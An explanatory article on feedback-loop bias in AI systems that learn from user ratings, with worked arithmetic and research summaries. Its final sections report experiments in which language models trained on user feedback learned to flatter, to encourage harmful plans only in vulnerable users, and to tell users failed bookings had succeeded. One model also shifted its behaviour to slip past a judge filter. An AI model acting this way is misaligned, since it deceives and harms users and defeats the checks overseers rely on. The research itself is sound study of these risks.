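# Feedback-Loop Bias in Systems That Learn from Their Users, and Who Is Responsible for It

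## What is feedback-loop bias in a system that learns from its users?

Many chatbots, search engines and recommender systems (programs that choose which items to show a person) learn from their users. Developers collect users' ratings, clicks and conversations and train the next version of the system on them. That version produces somewhat different outputs, and users' reactions to those outputs are used to train the version after it. This cycle, in which a system's outputs affect the training data of its next version, is a feedback loop. Feedback-loop bias is a systematic departure from a stated reference, such as the truth or the equal treatment of two groups, that a feedback loop creates, enlarges or maintains.

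The best-known example in chatbots is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when accuracy or their own interest calls for something else. Agreeable answers sometimes get better ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after a shift towards flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably contributed to the shift. No single user had much influence on it, so the bias raises a question of responsibility as well as a technical one.

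### From a thumbs-up to a new version

When a user presses the thumbs-up button under an answer from the chatbot Claude, its maker, Anthropic, stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that even if a user has opted out of training, rating an answer may add the entire conversation to the training data. A user whose signals enter the training of a later version is a contributor, whether or not they know it.

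The next step is filtering. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering in more detail, using logs from a large Chinese assistant. Rules and a locally run language model remove identifying details, and a further step discards sexual, violent or otherwise harmful conversations. The result was a test set rather than a training set, but the cleaning problem is much the same.

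For the rest of the path the fullest public account comes from Meta, where the signal was a heart instead of a thumb. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received one. That is far too few to judge every answer a new model might write, so they trained a reward model, a model that predicts from ratings how good a response is and then helps to train the main model. They assembled one million examples. Each held up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's response, and a label *y*: 1 if the response had received a heart, 0 if it had not. They oversampled the hearts until these made up 10% of the examples. The reward model outputs a probability *p* that a response will get a heart, and training adjusts it to reduce the average of

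−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

a quantity that is small when *p* is near 1 for the responses with hearts and near 0 for the others.

A response that gets no heart is labelled 0, so an answer that a satisfied user merely read counts the same as one that annoyed her. One heart changes *p* very little, but it does so for all similar responses, including those in conversations with people who never pressed anything. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, even when refusing is right, and the reward model learned to penalise refusals as a result. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that taught it this, but saw only marginal improvement and relied on a separate safety score instead.

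During training, the main model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, generated four candidate responses to a prompt, and the training update used the one that scored best. Three reward models scored the responses. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and Han and colleagues compared weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts. A penalty kept each new model close to a reference model, the earlier version from which training began. The penalty grows as the new model's probabilities for its responses move away from the reference model's.

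Developers test a new version before releasing it. OpenAI lists automated evaluations, hands-on checks by experts, safety tests, and finally an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Developers therefore use user signals twice, first to train the model and then to decide whether to release it. The reward model's scores can partly replace live user signals in the release decision. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. Han and colleagues recommend using the score, alongside other checks, to decide which models to release.

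In their own A/B test, Han and colleagues gave each version at least a million prompts. With the weight on hearts at 0.3, hearts rose by 28%, from roughly 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. At a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%. The new version also said goodbye more often, with "bye" appearing in 2.8% of messages, up from 0.72% in the baseline. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Han and colleagues report one pass through the cycle. If Meta trained again on that version's logs, the training data would already contain more goodbyes, which would close the loop.

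### Explicit and implicit signals

A user signal is anything a user does that a developer uses for training. Thumbs and hearts are explicit signals because the user means them as a judgement. Implicit signals are behaviour from which the developer infers a judgement, such as clicking, replying, or staying in the conversation.

Implicit signals are much more common than explicit ones. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues counted 65 explicit dislikes, 10,337 cases of a user repeating a question, and 4,773 of a user rephrasing one. They also counted 756 cases of what they call skimming, where the user sent the next message within 30 seconds and too soon to have properly read an answer of that length. A developer who wants enough data will be drawn to implicit signals, but they are hard to interpret. For example, a user who shares an answer may admire it or may want to show a friend how bad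 it is.

Users' praise can mislead a system that learns from it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted users' follow-up messages in two public collections of chatbot conversations into praise, rephrasing, pointing out an error (with or without a correction) and asking for clarification. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests picked at random, and when Liu and colleagues read them, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. Labelling such messages at scale is also difficult. When a language model marked each user turn as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, its labels matched the human ones about 55% of the time.

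Some methods don't use a reward model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training that compares a model's original answer with the answer the same model would give after seeing the user's follow-up message, so the correction comes from the conversation itself.

### Three ways of learning

Periodic retraining combines signals from many users into an occasional new version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year.

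Frequent online updates make the same cycle run much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, deployed a version of its coding model, converted users' responses into rewards, adjusted the model, tested it for regressions and released the result, all in about five hours. For an older feature that suggests code as the programmer types, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a version and collect the data for the next step. A shorter cycle gives a bias more chances to build up, but it also lets the developer see and correct a fault sooner.

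Memory, unlike periodic retraining and online updating, does not change the underlying model for everyone. The system keeps notes on one user's earlier conversations and uses them when that user returns. OpenAI accordingly offers separate controls for memory and training. Memory can still produce a feedback loop for one person, and OpenAI has seen cases in which it made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. If the settings allow it, a single conversation can feed both a user's memory and the shared training data.

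### Bias and its reference

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) observed that writers use "bias" both as a neutral description and as a reproach. They adopted the older, neutral sense of deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, such as the true value in a population, or moral. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) likewise hold that bias has meaning only relative to a goal or reference that somebody has chosen, and so is not an objective property of a system.

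For a system that learns from its users, the reference for judging bias might be factual accuracy, equal treatment of groups, or the views of the population. These can conflict. A chatbot could accurately reflect the opinions of its most active users and still be far from those of the public. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes several standards for equal treatment of two groups: equal rates of favourable decisions, equal error rates, and equally reliable predictions. Mathematical results show that these standards often cannot all be met at once.

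A simulation in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) shows how whether a model is biased depends on what its predictions are compared with. An online platform predicts whether each of 1,000 users will click on an item and recommends it to those whose predicted probability is above one half. Users' interest in the item, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other. A recommendation raises the chance of a click by 20%, and the lack of one lowers it by 20%. After the platform retrains the model on the clicks, the model predicts clicks well, but its predictions are about 0.2 above the first group's true interest and about 0.2 below the second group's.

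### Five types of feedback loop

A model can be biased before anyone uses it because its original training data were biased. If the developer never trained on user signals, this inherited bias would stay the same size. Separating it from the bias a feedback loop adds requires knowing what the system's outputs affect, and Pagan and colleagues distinguish five possibilities.

| Loop | What the output changes | Example |
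|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so later versions learn from native speakers. |
| Individual | The users themselves | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinion. |
| Feature | What the system observes about a user | A borrower repays a loan, and the credit score that lenders consult goes up. |
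| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A lender charges a "risky" borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer's hiring software learns only about the skills of people the employer hired. |

Several of these loops can operate at once. Retraining creates a model loop only if the system's earlier behavior affected the new data. A chatbot that trains on reactions to its own answers always has a model loop, because users can react only to answers that the current version gave.

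In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a feedback loop turned a nearly even split between two groups of users into a large imbalance. The platform began with 496 users in the first group and 504 in the second, which had less interest in the item on average. Users who received no recommendation left, and a group's chance of supplying the replacement rose with its share of the platform. After 10,000 steps, the second group had shrunk to 89 users, and it stayed at that size. This is entrenchment, in which a bias persists because the loop keeps producing data that support it. In the individual loop, by contrast, the groups' interests differed from the start, and recommendations widened the difference.

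Loops can also reduce bias. In another run, the platform began by underestimating the second group's interest by 0.2. Each recommendation provided new information about what users liked, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. Pagan and colleagues chose the rules of these simulations, so the results show that a loop can increase or reduce bias, but not which is more common in real products.

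### Four senses of "responsible"

Responsibility for the harm such a bias does can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of the word, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. An actor is causally responsible for an outcome if it is one of the causes, however minor. An actor is morally responsible if the outcome is attributable to it as an author and others may fairly blame it. Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a developer's duty to test a new version before release. Legal liability means that the law can impose a sanction on the actor. On this account, a chatbot can be a cause and can have tasks, but only people and institutions can bear duties, blame or liability. Those people and institutions include the contributors, the developer and the deployer,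 which is the organisation that puts the system to use, whether or not it built it.

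## How can many small signals entrench a bias?

Meta's test of training on hearts covered one pass through the feedback loop. Over many passes, a difference in users' reactions too small to notice in a conversation can determine what nearly every user sees.

A chatbot can open its answers with a compliment (phrasing A) or go straight to the point (phrasing B). Users approve of A 52% of the time and B 48%, and their opinions never change. The 52% may be an average over groups with opposite tastes, but the feedback loop responds only to the average. The first version of the chatbot uses each phrasing half the time.

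### Compounding

The developer keeps the answers that users approved of and trains the next version to reproduce them. Out of 1,000 answers, 500 use A, of which 260 win approval, and 500 use B, of which 240 do. The second version therefore uses A 52% of the time. Its answers go through the same filter, but now A starts ahead. Each round multiplies the odds of A (its share divided by B's share) by the same factor, so after *n* rounds

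odds of A = starting odds × (0.52/0.48)ⁿ.

If A and B start out even, A's share reaches 69% after 10 rounds and 92% after 30. A developer who tracked only user satisfaction would see little sign of this shift, because average approval rises only from 50% to 51.7% over those 30 rounds. Even if the first version used A in only one answer out of ten, A would overtake B after 28 rounds.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this result for generative models, programs that produce images or text. In their model, a user sees *K* outputs and picks one with probability proportional to *e*ʳ, where the reward *r* measures how much users like that output. The image generator Midjourney works much like this. It offers four images, the user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset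 has collected the enlarged images. If each version of a model learns only from the outputs users picked from the previous version, the average reward rises and variety falls until only the best-liked outputs remain. The guaranteed rise in each round is proportional to the variance in appeal among the outputs, so the system changes fastest while its outputs still vary in appeal.

The preference compounds faster when users choose among more answers at a time. When they compare only two, many pairs contain the same phrasing twice, and choosing between those answers favours neither phrasing. A 52% preference for A then compounds about half as fast as in the example. With a very large number of answers, it compounds at the full rate.

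A loop of this kind can produce a bias that isn't part of the selection rule. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image model on pictures that an image classifier recognised with high confidence, whatever the pictures showed. The classifier happened to be more confident about some of the ten classes than others, and the shares of the classes grew increasingly unequal.

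Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop for 20 rounds in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, the model generated 10,000 pictures and simulated users selected 5,000 for training. The share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% when the users initially preferred aeroplanes, and cats came to dominate when they initially preferred cats. The simulated preferences were far stronger than 52 to 48 and shifted slightly towards whatever the model produced. The experiment therefore supports the direction of change that the arithmetic predicts, but it can't be used to estimate how fast that change would happen in a real product.

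### The moving anchor

Most chatbot training includes a brake that the example so far has left out, the penalty that holds a new model close to a reference model. The developer maximises the average reward minus *b* times a measure of the distance between the two models, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If A's share is *q* in the reference model and *p* in the new one, training looks for the *p* that maximises

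*p r*_A + (1 − *p*) *r*_B − *b* [*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))].

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × exp((*r*_A − *r*_B)/*b*).

The new odds equal the reference odds times a factor that grows with the reward gap and shrinks as the penalty gets stronger. If the reward is the predicted approval rate, the gap is 0.04. With *b* = 0.1, the factor is *e*^0.4, or about 1.5, and one round of training raises A from 50% to 60%.

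The effect of further rounds depends on the reference model. If the developer trains again with the same rewards and keeps the original model as the reference, A's share stays at 60%, however many rounds follow. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, the factors multiply. After ten rounds the odds have grown by a factor of *e*^4, about 55, and A's share is 98%. Each version stays as close to its predecessor as the penalty requires, but the ten rounds together have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty.

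Ferbach and colleagues found the same equivalence. When users choose among very many outputs, *t* rounds of retraining on their picks produce the same model as one round of penalised training with *b* = 1/*t*. Compounding and the moving anchor are therefore the same process, and a fixed reference interrupts it.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is usually a fixed model, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same kind of training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run in which the penalty gradually came to dominate and left the model little room to improve, so the developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that such resets improved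 results on a summarising task and led the model towards answers that the reward model judged more accurately. They also note that some recent models drop the penalty on tasks where a rule can check the answer. These resets happen within one training run, but if each product update uses the current version as its reference, the reference also moves across updates without anyone deciding to reset it.

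In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested which model each round of training should start from, over four rounds of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training with a reward model). A small language model wrote pairs of answers, and a much larger model stood in for the human raters. Restarting every round from the original model was the most reliable method, although it discarded the main model's gains from earlier rounds. When each round continued from the latest model and also used it as the reference, the distance from the original accumulated. After the model had learned to exploit faults in the reward model, it failed to recover.

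A fixed reference limits drift only while the reward gap stays the same. If retraining the reward model widened the gap from 0.04 to 0.2, the same reference and penalty would allow A a share of 88%. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how this could happen. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, the main model produces more of it. Those answers then make up more of the data for the next reward model, which can reinforce the error. Ordinary training ignores this effect because it treats the reward model as fixed. In small tests, the failure was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued. Gauthier and colleagues prevented the failure in simulations and with a small Llama model by penalizing the influence of the main model's outputs on the next reward model.

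Wolf and colleagues report a more encouraging result, which seems to conflict with this. When they pooled the judgements from all rounds, the reward model became more accurate with each round and the main model exploited the reward model less. But the large model that supplied their judgements also served as the standard of quality, so its judgements were right by definition, and fresh ones could correct the reward model's mistakes. More feedback can't correct a tilt in what users themselves reward. In the example of the two phrasings, fresh judgements would confirm the four-point gap every time.

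### Chance

A loop can also entrench an outcome that nobody prefers. The standard illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles, and from this start it is equally likely to settle at any level between 0 and 100%. The early draws matter most. The first moves the share of red from a half to a third or two thirds, while the thousandth moves it by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

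In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used urns to model software that decides where the police patrol. Each day the software sends an officer to one of two districts, choosing each with probability proportional to the crimes already recorded there. The officer can record crimes only in the district visited. If the true crime rates are equal, the records behave like a Pólya urn. The software never learns that the rates are equal, and each district's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting records.

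Under that distribution, chance matters less when there are more records at the start. If each district starts with 10 recorded crimes, the final share has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points around one half. If each starts with 100, it is 3.5 points. Chance should therefore have little influence on chatbot behaviour that millions of signals already cover, and more on a new feature, a rare topic or a language with few users.

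The best-known evidence from people is the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor either to a group that saw no download counts or to one of eight separate "worlds", which showed how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

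Popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less so, in the worlds with download counts than in the independent group. Which songs succeeded also varied from world to world. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads. Quality still mattered. The songs the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and those it liked least rarely did well, but the rest could have a wide range of outcomes. Music Lab shared the urn's essential feature, a public count that influenced the choices later added to it, though it had no model that learned from its users. Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the differences between worlds to differences in taste.

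### Selective exposure

The patrol model behaves differently if the crime rates are unequal. Ensign and colleagues proved that if officers find a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. They also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Dividing patrols in proportion to those rates would send 56.7% of them to one district, but the simulation ended by sending all of them there. The number of recorded crimes depended on both how much crime there was and how often officers looked for it, but the software treated it as a measure of crime alone.

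Users of a chatbot or recommender likewise rate only what they see. Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2018), in *Iterated Algorithmic Bias in the Interactive Machine Learning Process of Information Filtering*, point out that if a system shows only the items it predicts a user will like, the user's reactions can reveal which items it was wrong to show but not which it was wrong to hold back. They call the items that a user has almost no chance of seeing the system's "blind spot". They simulated 200 rounds of recommending an item, recording the user's label and updating the model. Over those rounds, the model that chose items by predicted relevance moved further from the correct division between liked and disliked items.

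The same process can entrench the less popular of two options. In a reversed version of the example, users approve of B 52% of the time and of A 48%. In the first ten trials of each, A happens to win approval five times and B four times. A system that always uses the phrasing with the better record then chooses A. As more users rate A, its recorded approval falls towards 48%, but B's record stays at 40% because no user sees B again.

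Researchers simulated such effects in recommender systems before chatbots were widely used. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, 2018) repeatedly retrained recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. The simulated users' choices became more alike, but the users were no better off. Mansoury and colleagues (*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, 2020) started from real film ratings and added simulated reactions to each round of recommendations. Popular films took up a growing share of the recommendations, the range of recommended films narrowed, and users' recorded tastes shifted. The effects were generally stronger for women, who were the minority in these data. A group that supplies fewer ratings has less influence on what everyone sees, and so has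 fewer chances to show that its tastes differ.

A chatbot's blind spot is less complete, because a reward model can score an answer that no user has seen by comparing it with similar ones. But its scores are least reliable where it has the fewest examples. Rare answers can also disappear by chance. If a model uses a phrasing in one of every 1,000 answers on average, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of not containing it, and a next version trained only on that sample would have no example of it.

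### When does amplification level off?

Some loops amplify a bias only up to a point. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies models whose outputs end up in the data for later versions, as when people put a program's automatic photo tags online and a developer collects them. In photos of women in hospitals, for instance, it may be impossible to tell doctors from nurses. If two thirds of the existing tags are "nurse", a program that maximises its accuracy will tag every new photo "nurse". If these new photos double the size of the dataset, the share tagged "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A program that picks tags at random in the existing proportions will make more mistakes, but the share will stay at 67%.

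What matters, then, is whether a model's outputs resemble random samples from its training data. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method "uniformly faithful" if the bias of the model's outputs differs from the bias of its training data by no more than a small amount δ. If people supply *m* new examples per round and the model supplies *k*, they proved that the total amplification never exceeds

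δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*,

provided that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does. A simplified calculation shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that each training run adds a bias of δ, and that a fraction *f* of the next round's data carries the existing bias forward. The total is then δ + *f*δ + *f*²δ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − *f*). If the model supplies 80% of the new data, the limit is 5δ.

In their experiments, the size of δ made a large difference. An image classifier learned from a set in which half the pictures showed dogs, and the model labelled 80% of the new pictures in each round. After 90 rounds, the share of its predictions that were "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Another model labelled photos of people doing activities. For activities that the original data associated mainly with women, 70% of the human labels were female, but the model's first version predicted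 female 90% of the time. Sixteen rounds later, it did so 97% of the time. For activities associated with men, the predictions shifted towards male just as quickly.

With language models, the result depended on how the model chose its words. Taori and Hashimoto had a small model, GPT-2, complete sentences, and counted stray quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model drew its words at random from the more likely candidates, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 quotation marks per completion. When it searched for the most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. That is more than the formula allows, but the formula doesn't cover this method because the outputs don't behave like samples.

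In these experiments, all of the model's outputs went back into the data. User signals filter the outputs, which can cause drift even if δ is zero. A chatbot that reproduces its training data perfectly would still go from 50% to 52% in the first round of the earlier example, because the approved answers aren't a random sample of its answers. Taori and Hashimoto mention that people post the outputs they like, and leave the effect to future work.

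Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a more general account of when retraining settles down. Their subject is any model whose use changes the data it will later have to predict. Such a model is "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

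ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how much the data shift when the model changes, γ describes how sharply the training objective curves around its best solution, and β limits how abruptly the objective's slope can change. The condition means that the data must respond weakly enough for each correction to be smaller than the one before. Neural networks generally lack the curvature that the proof requires, so its guarantee doesn't extend to chatbots, though the condition is still a guide to what matters.

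A system can be stable and still biased. The lopsided mix of users in the simulation by Pagan and colleagues was stable. A chatbot that always uses phrasing A is also stable, because every approved answer it collects is another example of A.

### What damps a loop

One remedy is to mix in fresh data from outside the loop, which the system's own outputs haven't influenced. Suppose part of each round's training data comes from people who use A and B equally often, and the rest from approved answers. If outside data make up 1% of the mix, A's share settles at 94% instead of approaching 100%. With 10%, it settles at 66%, and with 50%, at 52%. The table compares this remedy with the other training methods, all starting with A's share at 50%.

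| Training method | After 1 round | After 10 | After 30 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved answers only | 52% | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| Users' picks from pairs of answers | 51% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| Approved answers with 10% outside data | 52% | 61% | 66% | 66% |
| Reward and penalty (*b* = 0.1), reference moves | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Reward and penalty (*b* = 0.1), reference fixed | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

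Outside data also helped in experiments with image models. When 90% of each round's data came from the original, balanced collection, Wei and colleagues found that all ten classes kept roughly equal shares for 20 rounds, whichever class the simulated users preferred at first. They also proved that enough outside data leads the system to the same end state from any starting point. But the proof relies on worst-case estimates and requires far more outside data than the experiments needed. For preferences as strong as those in the experiment, it holds only if less than one part in a billion of the data comes from users' picks, although 10% did no visible harm in practice.

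The composition of the outside data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues tried to keep each of four vulnerable classes above 8% of the output. All four fell short when an even mixture of outside data made up half of the training data. They all stayed above 8% when the mixture was chosen to favour them, even though outside data then made up only a third of the training data. The total cost was slightly higher because data for some of the classes was more expensive to collect. Deliberate manipulation is harder to counter. In the experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), real data pulled the outputs back towards the original distribution, but a limited amount failed to protect the model against malicious feedback.

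Keeping old data slows a feedback loop but does not stop it. If the developer adds newly approved answers to a growing collection and never discards any, the collection has to become about a thousand times larger before A's share rises from 50% to 63%. The share rises faster if the developer trains only on the latest signals.

Exploration addresses selective exposure by deliberately showing some options that the system wouldn't otherwise choose. If the chatbot uses phrasing B in 5% of its answers regardless of B's record, 50,000 answers will include 2,500 trials of B. That is enough to estimate B's approval rate to within about two percentage points, and so to correct an estimate that chance made too low in the first ten trials. The burden falls on the users who receive answers that the system predicts they will like less.

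The developer can also correct for unequal exposure when counting the signals. Ensign and colleagues discard recorded crimes in proportion to how often the police visit a district. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and only 10% in the other. In simulations, this brought the division of patrols back to the true ratio of crime rates. Adding crimes that residents report was less effective. If residents' reports and officers' discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula still sends about 60% of patrols to the first Oakland district instead of 56.7%, even on the generous assumption that residents report crime equally well everywhere.

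Applying the same correction to the two phrasings would make A's share settle at 52%, matching its share of approval. That helps only if the developer wants the shares to follow users' opinions. A system that maximises approval will use A every time, and will do so more reliably the more accurately it has measured the four-point gap through exploration.

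## What do experiments show about training language models on user feedback?

Users' reactions often carry information beyond taste, which is all that approval reflects in the example of the two phrasings. Someone who runs a chatbot's code and gets an error learns something about the answer that a paid rater might miss.

### Gains from raw conversations

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports what models gained from training on users' replies, without any ratings. The training favours each word in the model's response that the user's next message makes more probable in hindsight, and discourages each word it makes less probable. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the surplus words become less probable. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move, so training hardly changes the model.

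The training data were 14,000 real conversations in which users had reacted to the answers. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, improved slightly on all five tests. Its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and for creative writing from 13.7% to 16.2%. A model half that size gained more on a test of general answer quality (37.9% to 46.1%) but got slightly worse at maths and coding. When the smaller model learned to copy the answers in these conversations instead, its general quality score fell to 18.9%, so the gains came from the users' reactions rather than the answers.

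The method also adapted quickly to individual users. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adjusted to match them.

That speed is also a risk. The paper acknowledges that follow-up messages may reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers, that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time, and that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from hostile feedback. The main experiment also didn't create a feedback loop, because other models had written the answers in the 14,000 conversations and Qwen never trained on reactions to its own output. None of the five tests measured sycophancy.

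### Four simulated settings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a language model on simulated user feedback to its own responses. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model answered many simulated users, and another language model estimated how satisfied each user would be. The best-rated conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down. Training made the thumbs-up responses more probable and the thumbs-down responses less probable, and the updated model then answered the next batch of users. The rounds continued until ratings stopped rising.

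Williams and colleagues picked four settings in which they expected trouble:

- In the therapy setting, users felt drawn to something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and gave high ratings to encouragement.
- In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the failure.
- In the advice setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, and rated the chatbot after they had decided.
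- In the political setting, users' questions revealed their opinions, and users preferred agreement.

The model behaved well almost everywhere at first. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and theft, leaving out the dangers of what users were considering, and agreeing with even extreme political views. In the booking setting, it told users that failed bookings had gone through, or asked whether they really wanted to visit New York given the weather. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

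The model learned these responses from ratings, without anyone writing examples for it to imitate. A model's answers vary at random, and those that happened to be slightly more encouraging got better ratings. The tendency to encourage then compounded as in the 52% example, but with a much larger gap in approval.

The booking setting depends on what users can see, so no user has to be vulnerable. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) found a similar weakness in very small models that retrained every night on the day's apparent successes. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could read the conversation but not the company's database. A separate model interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for.

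In Kongsilp's shopping test, users knew the full outcome, but their politeness still disrupted training. An early version of the model that interpreted their feedback classified thanks for a failed attempt as approval, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night of training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to those trained on true outcomes, but clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 performance had fallen to that of a model judging its own work. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the training examples correlated with final performance at −0.81.

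### Why 2% of users can be enough

In their first experiments, Williams and colleagues had every user reward harmful answers. They then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing two kinds of user. Vulnerable users had profiles implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others were independent and rated sound advice more highly. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while still advising everyone else properly. The result also held when the profiles didn't describe the users as gullible.

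The penalty formula from the previous section helps to explain this, because it applies separately to each kind of prompt. Suppose that vulnerable users approve of encouragement 50 percentage points more often than of caution, that everyone else approves of it 50 points less often, and that *b* = 0.1. A model that couldn't tell them apart would face an average gap of

0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48,

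and encouragement would die out. A model that can tell them apart faces a gap of +0.5 whenever it talks to a vulnerable user. One round of training multiplies the odds of encouragement by *e*^5, or about 150. An answer that began at one in 1,000 reaches 13% after one round and, if the reference model moves, 96% after two.

The proportion of vulnerable users doesn't appear in that calculation, but it determines how many examples the model has to learn from. There must therefore be some lower limit, though Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect was weakening when 2% of users were vulnerable.

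User feedback can therefore bias a model in two ways. A majority, even a slim one, shifts the default that everyone gets, as with the two phrasings, and this happens even if the model has no information about the person it is answering. A minority can also make the model behave differently only when it detects cues associated with those users. The minority can be small, but its members must give recognisable cues and react strongly.

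Ordinary tests can miss harmful behavior that a model learns to show only to a minority of users, because its default behavior doesn't change. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their models. Scores often barely changed, even when all users had rewarded harmful answers. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the model's scores matched those of the original model.

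### Why safety data and filters helped only partly

One remedy tested was to add examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy setting, although they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A plausible reason is that general safety examples reinforce the model's default behavior but don't remove the reward for treating certain users differently.

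The other remedy was to filter the conversations before training, using a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to read each one and remove those that were harmful. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, including one that judged by written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

The filter fell short for two reasons. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the judge often missed the problem. With the filter in place, the booking model stopped inventing successful bookings and instead discouraged users from booking, which was harder for the judge to detect.

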